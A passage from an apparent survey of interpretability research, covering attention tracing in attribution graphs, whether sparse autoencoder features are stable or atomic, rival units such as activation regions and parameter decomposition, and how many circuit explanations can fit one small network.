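Error nodes at least show where something is missing, but inactive latents don't appear in the graph at all, even though their inactivity may be the explanation. If a model writes "is" because no plural latent is active, a graph for that prompt alone won't show them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compare two prompts. To study why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers some questions and declines others, they used the famous name Michael Jordan and an invented one, Michael Batkin, and focused on latents active in at least one of the two runs. The second prompt shows which absence is relevant, as the foil does in Lavelle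 and colleagues' account.

### Why a head attended to one word

Ameisen and colleagues choose to freeze attention because this keeps every edge a simple multiplication, but it leaves a large gap, since the graph can't explain why each head attended where it did. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this "Sally" to the earlier one but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like this.

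Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this step. A head gives each earlier position a score by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from the earlier one. If we write both positions' activations as sums of latents, the score also splits into a sum, with one term for each pair of latents:

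score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢ · W dⱼ) + terms with biases and errors

Here f and g are the latents' strengths at the current and earlier positions, each d is a latent's direction, and W is a matrix of the head's weights. In the Sally example, the large terms came from pairing latents at the second "Aunt" with latents for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues reversed the latents for such names on "Sally", only in the input to certain heads' keys, the model wrote common aunts' names instead.

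Positions compete for attention, so one score by itself doesn't explain why the head attended to "Sally" *rather than* "visiting". The difference between the two positions' scores determines the odds between them, because the same formula turns scores into attention and logits into probabilities. A foil therefore works here as it does for words. Kamath and colleagues have the scores for every position, but no automatic way to find the important negative terms.

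The extension also changed which causes some explanations include. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "no" when asked whether it is red. Fairly similar latents on "banana" led to both answers, and the main difference was which heads carried their influence. One set of heads responds when the two words match, and another when they clash. A graph with frozen attention shows the causes that the two answers share but omits the one that distinguishes them.

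Chains of attention heads create too many paths to separate, so Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer. The drawback is that edges passing through MLPs are no longer simple multiplications, and may hold only for small changes around the prompt.

Other researchers replace the attention heads as well as the MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) did this in a two-layer model and traced how, when a word recurs, the model predicts the word that followed it earlier. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now offers attribution graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, listing the latents that made each attention unit attend where it did. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead breaks down the attention scores inside existing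 heads, in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Some work still freezes attention, such as *DifFRACT* (2026), which makes attribution graphs for an image generator.

When a graph is extended to explain attention, the trace can go further but still stop at an error node. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The original graph showed only that the model copied the letter "B". The graph that explained attention showed that heads attended to option B because latents for "correct answer" were active there, and moving these latents to another option changed the model's choice. But when they tried to trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, error nodes obscured the inputs from the question.

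## Experiments on whether features can be divided further

Even a trace without error nodes ends at latents, and someone can still ask what a latent is made of. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They called the proposal "deliberately speculative" and compared it with three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann was right that the cell is the basic unit of living things, but he also thought, quite wrongly, that cells form in much the way crystals do.

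Some of Olah and colleagues' best evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which some neurons each respond to curves in one orientation. When they rotated an image, one of these neurons gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. They also set weights by hand, following their understanding of how the network detects curves, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. The curve detectors took most of their input from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers, so a unit that is "fundamental" in this sense can have causes, and it might also have parts, as cells do.

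Later researchers asked the stricter question of whether features are atomic, meaning not combinations of other features. In language models, they have mostly studied the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The results are hard to interpret because a latent may divide due to how the SAE represents the network rather than how the network itself works.

### Splitting and absorption

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a single-layer language model. One latent responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger SAE, this latent was replaced by three, an effect called feature splitting: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The three narrow latents may be the real features, which the small SAE had blurred together, or the network may have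 a general base64 feature that the large SAE combined with other things.

*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) counts splitting a feature as desirable if it introduces a new conceptual distinction, and as undesirable if it produces, say, dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, traces splitting to the quantity that training minimises. For a standard SAE, this is roughly:

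loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activations x, each f is the strength of a latent, and λ sets how heavily training penalises activity. Every latent's direction has length 1.

Suppose a network represents the word "short" by adding 3 units of a "starts with S" direction to 4 units of a "the word 'short'" direction, at right angles to the first. Two latents can reproduce this sum with a training penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. A single latent that points along the sum reproduces it just as well with a penalty of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Training therefore favours a "short" latent that includes the "starts with S" direction. The general "starts with S" latent then doesn't activate for "short", although it still activates for other words that start with S. David Chanin and colleagues described this effect, called feature absorption, in 2024.

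Dorrell proves a more general result, that in an optimal dictionary no latent is active only when one particular other latent is also active. Since every labrador is a dog, the dictionary can't have one latent that is active for all dogs and another that is active only for labradors. Either each breed gets its own latent and there is no "dog" latent, which is splitting, or the "dog" latent is active only for dogs that no more specific latent covers, which is absorption. Dorrell checked about 3,700 latents from an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no pair that broke this rule on text like the training data, though some pairs broke it on French, German and computer code.

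By the same arithmetic, splitting can continue until every data point has its own latent, because that gives the lowest loss in a wide enough dictionary. Points in the same direction can share a latent. This result assumes an SAE that minimises the loss perfectly, and it may not hold for types of SAE with a different loss. Still, it means that a split is poor evidence of how the network itself divides things.

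Pythia-70m's SAE has separate plural latents for people and for objects, which could have arisen this way. If the network adds a general plural direction to a direction for people, the SAE might merge the two into a "plural people" latent. The network would then have one plural feature, even though its SAE has several plural latents.

### Taking latents apart

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents.

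The test for completeness, called stitching, moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the smaller SAE lacked the information in the added latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now represents it twice, so the new latent should replace an old one.

Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they first sorted the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE, 657 had a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smallest. Adding one of these to the smallest SAE usually reduced its error, and adding all of them reduced it by almost 10%. One of them, which responded to the phrase "make sure", had no counterpart in the smallest SAE.

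The small dictionaries were therefore incomplete. The error kept falling as the dictionaries grew, from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, so even the largest dictionary was incomplete.

Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, as if the larger SAE had combined them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and describe a blue square using two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, so that a single latent describes the blue square. The larger dictionary is sparser, but "blue square" is less basic than "blue" and "square".

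To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. An ordinary SAE breaks activations into latents, while this "meta-SAE" breaks latents into meta-latents. It had 2,304 meta-latents with which to rebuild the 49,152 directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs, and used about four for each. Here are some of the results:

| Latent | Its meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, German, famous people, astronomy, electricity, an initial capital E |
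| Rugby | sports, sports leagues, activities and actions, Ireland, an initial R |
| Android (the operating system) | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

The language model GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and tried to identify that latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so a vague description would often have been enough to identify the right one.

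The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Much of what makes a latent specific could be in the other 45%, since "scientist", "German" and "famous" describe Max Planck as well as they describe Einstein. Some meta-latents, such as Californian cities for Android, also look more like associations than parts.

A better reason to take the decompositions seriously is that the meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from that SAE, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. So the pieces weren't just artifacts of the meta-SAE, though they could still be artifacts of SAEs in general.

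Leask and colleagues say they don't know whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to try SAEs of several sizes and use whichever suits the task. This resembles how Machamer, Darden and Craver describe biologists choosing the level at which to end an explanation.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

If SAEs found the network's own units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same units. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if separate training runs, given unlimited data, are guaranteed to produce approximately the same dictionary and strengths, apart from the order and sign of the entries.

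In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average similarity. Each latent has one direction for reading activations and another for writing them, and they counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner under both directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7. In an SAE with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared.

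Leask and colleagues had found that 94% of latents had a close match in another SAE of the same size. Some of the difference comes from what each group compared:

| Study | Model | Latents | Shared by two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | several sizes | 94% |
| Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
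| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160m | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The overlap falls as dictionaries grow, and Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend when they varied only the size. The type of SAE matters too. Leask and colleagues used ReLU SAEs, which penalise total activity as in Dorrell's loss. TopK SAEs, which instead allow a fixed number of active latents, are less stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two types on GPT-2, 81% of a ReLU SAE's latents reappeared in nearly every run, compared with 52% for a TopK SAE with a similar number active. But the ReLU SAE captured 83% of the variance in the activations, while the TopK SAE captured 89%.

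Many of the latents that only one run finds still seem meaningful. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when the latent was active, although the latent's closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only about 0.1. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the others.

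But a good description doesn't show that a latent corresponds to anything the network learned. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the latents reappeared from run to run, yet many got high scores for their descriptions.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on ordinary GPT-2 to see what kind of latent fails to reappear from one run to the next. About 10% of latents turned up in almost none of the other runs. These tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them changed the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents did, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for them activating less often.

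Different runs found different unstable latents, but their directions lay in roughly the same region of the activation space. In a simulation with 100 known features, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a direction for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. An unstable latent could therefore mean that atomic features exist but SAEs can't separate them, or that the network uses the whole region and there is no preferred way to divide it.

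Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's latents reappear when it is retrained with a different random seed, and that broader groups of related latents may be more consistent. The finding that a model has latents for plural nouns may therefore be more reliable than any particular division of those latents into ones for people and ones for objects.

### A theory of atomic features

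In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argued that most of these findings are compatible with atomic features. They begin with a postulate. If f(x) is the vector that a model produces for a text x, then:

f(x) = Az(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Each a is the direction of one atomic feature, or atom, and each z is that feature's nonnegative strength in the text. There may be far more atoms than entries in the vector, but each text uses at most K of them. A headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon might use atoms for tennis, each player, England and a championship match.

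The postulate also requires that different sparse descriptions never produce the same vector. Formally, there must be a constant γ > 0 such that, for every list of strengths v with at most 2K non-zero entries:

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

If two descriptions z and z′ give the same vector, then A(z − z′) = 0. Each uses at most K atoms, so their difference has at most 2K non-zero entries. By the inequality, ‖z − z′‖ is then zero, so the two descriptions are the same.

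This doesn't yet make the atoms unique, because a completely different dictionary might describe the same vectors. To exclude that, Peng and colleagues add a richness condition. For every set of K atoms, there must be texts that use them in enough different proportions. When K is 2, the pairs of strengths for any two atoms must not all fall on a finite number of lines through zero.

Given the postulate and richness, they prove that any rival dictionary that reproduces every vector exactly can't use fewer than K entries per text. If it has fewer entries in total than the original, it must use at least 2K of them for at least one text. If it is the same size and never needs more than K per text, it is the original dictionary in a different order. They checked the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies each step.

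In Leask and colleagues' coloured-shapes example, the most efficient dictionary depends on how much the feature strengths vary. If "blue" and "square" are either fully on or off, every blue square has the same strengths, 1 and 1, so a single "blue square" direction is enough. The nine-latent dictionary can then describe every shape exactly with one latent at a time, which is more efficient than using the six simple features. If the strengths vary freely, one direction can't cover all the proportions, and separate "blue" and "square" directions work better.

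Richness is a strong assumption about language. It requires texts for every possible set of K atoms, but some atoms can't occur together. For example, a text can't be both entirely in French and entirely in English, so the theorem would not cover a model that had atoms for both.

### Why a small dictionary might find real atoms

No SAE has room for every atom, so Peng and colleagues also needed a result about dictionaries that are too small. They explain it with a game in which you invent a limited vocabulary to describe your daily life. If you see a tree by a sidewalk every morning, you could invent the word "sidewalktree" and describe both in one word. But you would have to call a tree on its own a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Your vocabulary would be as large as if you had chosen "tree" and "sidewalk", and your descriptions would be longer.

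The recovery principle is the mathematical version. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active in a text, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary with m entries approximately recovers atom i if:

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

C is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary recovers more atoms, starting with the most common. The principle assumes that any two atoms sometimes occur apart, since otherwise there would be no way to tell "tree" from "sidewalk". It also assumes that the SAE may use K latents per text, but nobody knows K for a real model.

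The guarantee is fairly weak. If the atoms' probabilities fall with the square of their rank, it covers a number of atoms proportional to the square root of m, so a dictionary with 100 times as many entries is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than guaranteed.

Three predictions follow:

- many latents in a small SAE should have matches in all larger ones
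- SAEs trained on different texts should share the latents that are common in both
- large enough SAEs should have latents for both general and specific categories, such as "pet" and "dog"

The last prediction goes against the usual picture of splitting. Peng and colleagues explain it with molecules, which are latents that mix several atoms. With room for one latent, an SAE might learn a direction that is mostly "pet". With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent responds to all pets. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, so one latent again responds to all pets.

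### Results on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Embedding models turn a whole text into one vector so that a computer can search for or compare texts. For each model, they trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts. They again counted two directions as a match if their similarity was at least 0.7.

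Of the 4,096 latents in one SAE, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in every larger SAE. More common latents were more likely to have matches, as the theory predicts. For an SAE with 32,768 latents, the proportions fell to 48.5% and 38.9%. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) found a similar result in a network trained on molecules. In an early layer, over 80% of a smaller dictionary's latents had matches in a larger one, with a stricter threshold of 0.9. Deeper layers had fewer matches.

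For the second prediction, they compared SAEs trained on five collections of text, including one drawn from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of latents had matches. One collection contained all the others, so some of the SAEs compared were trained on partly the same texts. But principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in the same data, produced matches for at most 15% of directions, and usually about 1%.

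To test the third, they looked for latents that matched known categories of words, cities and living things. Latents for both general and specific categories were on average most accurate in the two largest SAEs. One general latent responded to words starting with "a". In the Gemini SAE with 512 latents, it responded to 96% of words starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent responded to only 24%, because another latent responded to those words instead. With 131,072 latents, the figure was back to 95%.

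Peng and colleagues also write the smaller SAEs' latents as mixtures of atoms, such as 0.85 "ab" plus 0.36 "a". But they use the largest SAE's latents as the atoms, which guarantees that the largest SAE looks pure. The drop and recovery in the "a" latent's coverage is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that choice.

The drop and recovery disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many latents per text as the largest. Splitting may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active latents rather than from the dictionary's size. This fits the theory but makes the third prediction hard to refute. If a general latent fails to return, a defender of the theory can say that the SAE is still too small or has the wrong number of active latents. The first prediction is also loose, because the theory doesn't say what proportion should match, so Peng and colleagues could have counted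 40% as a success too.

The three tests show that certain directions are stable and that some latents correspond to categories people recognise. None of the tests traced an output, and an embedding model doesn't write text. To show that such a latent explains why a model wrote "are" rather than "is", someone would have to find it in a language model and change it. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions inside language models next.

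### Which findings conflict

Most of the disagreement about stability is about how to describe similar numbers. Peng and colleagues retrained three of their Gemini SAEs with a new seed. The share of latents with matches fell from 92% in the SAE with 512 latents to 87% in the one with 4,096 and 54.5% in the one with 32,768, while the number of matching latents rose from 470 in the smallest to 17,856 in the largest. Paulo and Belrose conclude from similar falls in the share that SAEs diverge as they grow. But a larger SAE can recover more of the same directions and also add many that depend on the seed. The recovery principle leads us to expect that larger SAEs will recover more of the same directions.

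Experiments conflict over which sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents are the parts. Leask and colleagues break the latents of a large SAE into directions like those of a small one, while Peng and colleagues break the latents of small SAEs into those of a large one. Both decompositions can be roughly correct, so their accuracy can't show whether "Einstein" is made of "scientist" and "German" or a blurred "scientist" is made of Einstein and other people.

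Peng and colleagues have some evidence for their view. If the latents for "ab", "ad" and "ap" all contained a general "a" direction, they would point in similar directions. The typical similarity among latents for words starting with "a" was 0.144 in the Gemini SAE with 32,768 latents, but 0.008 in the largest SAE. So in this case the largest SAE seems to have separated out the shared part. Leask and colleagues tested smaller SAEs with about 42 latents active at a time, on a different kind of model. A meta-SAE trained on Peng and colleagues' largest dictionary would be a fairer test of whether its latents still divide.

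Predictions about very large dictionaries also differ. Dorrell predicts that latents keep splitting, while Peng and colleagues predict that the general ones come back. Both can be right, because they assume different kinds of training. Dorrell's loss penalizes every unit of activity, so merging two latents always reduces the penalty. In Peng and colleagues' version, a text can use up to K latents without extra penalty, so merging doesn't help unless the SAE is short of capacity.

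Much of the other evidence doesn't address whether features can be divided further. Matching latents across sizes and seeds tests their stability, but a stable latent may still have parts. An "Einstein" latent, for example, could appear in every SAE and still combine several features. SAEs can also miss atoms that exist, as the simulation with 20 features in a plane shows. Peng and colleagues' postulate excludes that simulation because any three directions in a plane can cancel out, so different sparse descriptions would give the same vector. The postulate doesn't clearly exclude GPT-2, whose unstable latents spread over about 60% of the available dimensions.

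### What an explanation needs from its units

Zhang and Wang start from what people want to do with the units. They define an atomic unit relative to an explanatory interface, meaning the set of items to which an explanation assigns credit. For a dictionary to serve as a good set of such units, they require five things:

- No two units represent the same concept.
- Every concept has a unit.
- Each unit represents only one concept.
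- No unit is permanently inactive.
- Only a few units are active on any input.

Together, all but the last amount to a one-to-one match between units and concepts. The last is included because a person can't use an explanation with a thousand terms, even if each term is clear. Someone still has to decide how finely to divide the concepts. Whether "plural people" needs its own unit, for example, depends on the question being asked.

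Zhang and Wang therefore use "atomic" in a weaker sense than Peng and colleagues, whose atoms belong to the model's representation whether or not anyone finds them useful. Zhang and Wang's unit can satisfy all five requirements and still have parts. They also say that meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee that a latent has a causal role, since a network might not use even a perfectly clear latent.

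The experiments covered more than 600 SAEs, with special attention to dominant latents, which account for the largest share of an SAE's total activity. One language model described each latent from texts on which it was highly active. A second model used the description to rank three new texts by how active the latent would be on each. Random guessing gives the right order one time in six. The ranking was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest.

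The gap was small, and two of the seven types of SAE showed no significant gap. But it was the opposite of what Zhang and Wang had expected, and it persisted when they compared latents that were active equally often. Dominant latents also tended to be more redundant. In the typical SAE, they had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (similarity above 0.7) as the average latent.

Redundancy like this could inflate the matches that Peng and colleagues found, because a latent with several near-duplicates is more likely to be matched. They therefore repeated the comparison across collections of text and discarded any latent with more than one possible match. The range hardly changed, from 26–59% to 25–57%, so near-duplicates don't account for those matches.

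Zhang and Wang examined one redundant pair of latents in an SAE for Pythia-160m. One latent responds to "the", and the other to possessives such as "my" and "whose". One was active 316 times and the other 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Their output directions still had a similarity of 0.74. Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the model's activations on 18 prompts where neither latent was active. Both directions raised the logit of the word "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average.

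Zhang and Wang use the term feature sharding for this, where the SAE divides one effect among several latents according to the context. A trace would show the "the" latent in one sentence and the possessive latent in another, as if the model had two reasons for favouring "aim". The division may not matter to someone asking why the model wrote "aim" rather than another word. To check, researchers would have to compare the two latents' effects on the logit difference between "aim" and that word.

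## Parameters, activation regions and circuits as rival basic units

If a sparse autoencoder can spread one effect over several latents, activations may be the wrong place to look for basic units. Some researchers instead look for them in the weights, which are the same for every prompt, and others in regions of activation space or whole circuits.

### Reading the weights as a program

Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compared a trained network to a program in machine code, which has no variable names. In this comparison, the weights, or parameters, are the program, the architecture is the processor that runs it, and the activations are its memory. This suggests that weights are worth studying because they are a finite description that covers every possible prompt, and nobody can test a network on all of them.

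However, a weight means nothing by itself. Suppose a weight of 2.6 connects two places in a network's memory. We can't tell what it does until we know that the first place records whether the subject is plural and the second records how much higher "are" scores than "is". Olah therefore called finding the variables "arguably" the central task. With the right variables, we could read each weight separately, as a connection between two features. On this view, features and weights aren't really rivals, since we use features to describe what the weights compute.

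This makes the choice of variables more important. Olah rejected defining a feature as any function of the input, because "car or cat" would then be as good a feature as "car". He preferred to define features as the independent units that a representation divides into, but that definition assumes such units exist.

### Regions where the network is linear

Another proposal starts from which neurons in a network are on and which are off. Many networks use neurons that pass on their input if it is positive (on) and output zero otherwise (off). If we fix the state of every neuron, each layer only multiplies and adds, so a network built from such layers becomes a single linear function.

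*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proved that all the inputs that produce the same on-off pattern of neurons form a convex polytope, a solid shape with flat sides. A first-layer neuron is on when w · x + b > 0, which puts x on one side of a flat boundary. For a fixed first-layer pattern, the second layer's inputs are linear in x, so its neurons add more flat boundaries, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

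*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposed these polytopes as the atoms of neural networks and groups of them as the molecules. It predicted that a direction with several unrelated meanings would overlap with several regions, each with a single meaning, and that boundaries between regions would follow boundaries between meanings.

Such regions would suit contrastive explanation. Inside one region, the logit difference between "are" and "is" is exactly a · x + c, so we can divide it among the entries of x. If "key" and "keys" fall in different regions, we also have to explain which neurons switched.

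N neurons allow up to 2^N activation patterns, so a layer of 3,072 neurons could have more regions than there are atoms in the universe, and two prompts might never share one. Regions therefore explain little until someone groups them, which requires a separate criterion. Many language models also use smooth neurons with no exact on-off boundary, and attention multiplies activations together, so the exact version of the theory doesn't apply to them.

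The paper's third prediction, that activation regions determine where a feature's direction keeps its meaning, is still a useful warning. When Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas latents by −4 to change "Austin" to "Sacramento", they may have pushed the network into regions that ordinary text never reaches.

### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition searches a network's weights for units without first choosing features. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) wrote a network's full list of weights as a sum of components, each a list of the same length. It defined the network's mechanisms as the components that minimise the length of the description of its behaviour on each input, summed over the training data. Each component took as much memory as the whole network, so a second method, stochastic parameter decomposition, used much smaller pieces and tested them by removing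 random combinations.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this to a complete, if small, language model. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and call their method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It divides each matrix of weights, W, into simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece reads one direction, v, and writes to one direction, u. Given activations x, the first piece outputs u₁(v₁ · x), so it has no effect if x has nothing along v₁. Δ is whatever the pieces leave out. Training then works as follows:

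1. A second network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. An importance of 0 means that removing the piece should make no difference there.
2. The method multiplies each piece by a number m between g and 1. A piece with g = 1 has to stay, while a piece with g = 0 can stay, go or shrink.
3. It runs the altered network and measures how far the next-word probabilities have moved from the original ones.
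4. It repeats this with random values of m and with values chosen to do as much damage as possible. The second kind is the adversarial part.
5. It adjusts the pieces and importances to reduce the damage, with penalties for marking many pieces as important, for using a piece on many inputs, and for a large Δ.

The unimportant pieces must be removable in any combination, which is stricter than being able to remove them all at once. Suppose one piece adds 3 to the lead of "are" and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the lead unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important.

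This rule also discourages the splitting that affects sparse autoencoders. If someone divided a plural piece into overlapping pieces for people and for objects, and marked only one as important for each noun, both might still respond to "teachers". Switching the unmarked one back on would then make the output too strong. When Braun and colleagues ran the method with between half and four times the usual number of available pieces, it used about the same number each time. The transcoders they trained for comparison used more latents as their dictionaries grew. This is encouraging, though two runs could use the same number of pieces and still divide the weights differently.

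The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. Braun and colleagues divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 possible pieces, of which 9,972 were in use. Only 205 of those, about 2%, were needed to process an average token. They left out the table of token vectors, so the decomposition can't show how the vector for "keys" marks the plural.

Keeping only the important pieces reduced the quality of the model's predictions to about what the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training, depending on the cut-off for importance. The pieces also failed a harder version of the adversarial test. The KL divergence between the altered and original probabilities, which is zero when they match, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging values of m and 25 after 160 steps. Braun and colleagues say that perfect resistance to this test wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but a divergence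 this large means that pieces marked as unimportant can still matter a great deal in some combinations.

Some of the best evidence for the pieces comes from attention. Several heads in the second layer attend to recent tokens, and one pair of pieces accounts for much of this behaviour across the heads. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed that attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong. An explanation that used heads as its units would therefore list several causes for behaviour that seems to have a single cause in the weights.

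Other pieces of the weights look less basic. Two of them overlap, with one responding to "it" and the other to "there", "here" and "it". Another responds to female names and words about women but also to scientific text, so a piece of the weights can apparently have several meanings, as a neuron can.

### "Her" rather than "his"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Braun and colleagues searched for the pieces behind this prediction in two ways. One search included the adversarial test and kept 150 pieces. The other required only that the chosen pieces predict "her" when they ran without the rest, and it kept six. They then measured the probability of "her" under different treatments of the remaining pieces:

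| Pieces kept | The rest switched off | The rest set at random | The rest set to do most damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100% | 99.9% | 44% |
| 6 | 90% | 97% | under 0.05% |

Four of the six pieces carry information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to "lost" by promoting words such as "her" and "him". Together, the six predict "her" more strongly than the full model does, partly because the pieces that favour other words are switched off. They therefore give a poor account of how the full model arrives at "her". Braun and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by switching everything else off.

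Both searches required a high probability of "her" against every other word, so neither was contrastive. The answer therefore includes the response to "lost", which would support "his" as well. For "The prince lost", the adversarial search kept 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 from the princess sentence at the same positions. These shared pieces include the response to "lost" but not the pieces that carry femaleness. A contrastive answer could probably leave out many of the 95, though a shared piece might still be more active in one sentence than in the other.

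The six pieces for "his" predicted "his" even on the princess sentence. Braun and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to the masculine unless something contradicts it, much as Pythia-70m defaults to the singular. Consistent with this, removing one of the femaleness pieces from the full model changed its top prediction from "her" to "his".

They also rewrote a single piece by hand so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples also worked and had fewer side effects. They chose the task because the model seemed to have pieces devoted to emoticons, so the edit shows only that some pieces have a separable function.

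### Many explanations of one small network

Suppose we know everything a network does, and every activation along the way. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether that is enough to settle on one explanation. They used networks so small that they could list the candidates. Their main example computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build it from simpler logic gates, including:

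- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still gave every correct answer with everything else removed. They then found an average of 536 ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, or about 45,500 labelled circuits in all.

One neuron can have several labels, depending on the threshold above which we count it as "on". For example, a neuron might have an activation of 0 when inputs A and B are both false, 0.4 when only one is true and 0.9 when both are true. It computes "A or B" if the threshold is 0.2, and "A and B" if the threshold is 0.6.

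Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They then checked whether swapping those values between inputs always had the effect the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts didn't leave a single explanation either.

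This may not apply to language models, for two reasons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model learns far more than four tasks. The test for circuits was also lenient, of the same kind that the six pieces for "her" passed. A test that switched the other parts back on in damaging combinations would probably reject some of the 85 circuits, but it might still leave more than one.

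Another objection is that the neuron with three levels of activation outputs something closer to a count of its true inputs than to "or" or "and", and the ambiguity arises because we insist on calling it on or off. Someone who believes in one correct explanation could say that "or" and "and" are both rough summaries of that count. The reply is fair, but it gives up the simple logical units that made the explanation attractive.

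### When any algorithm fits

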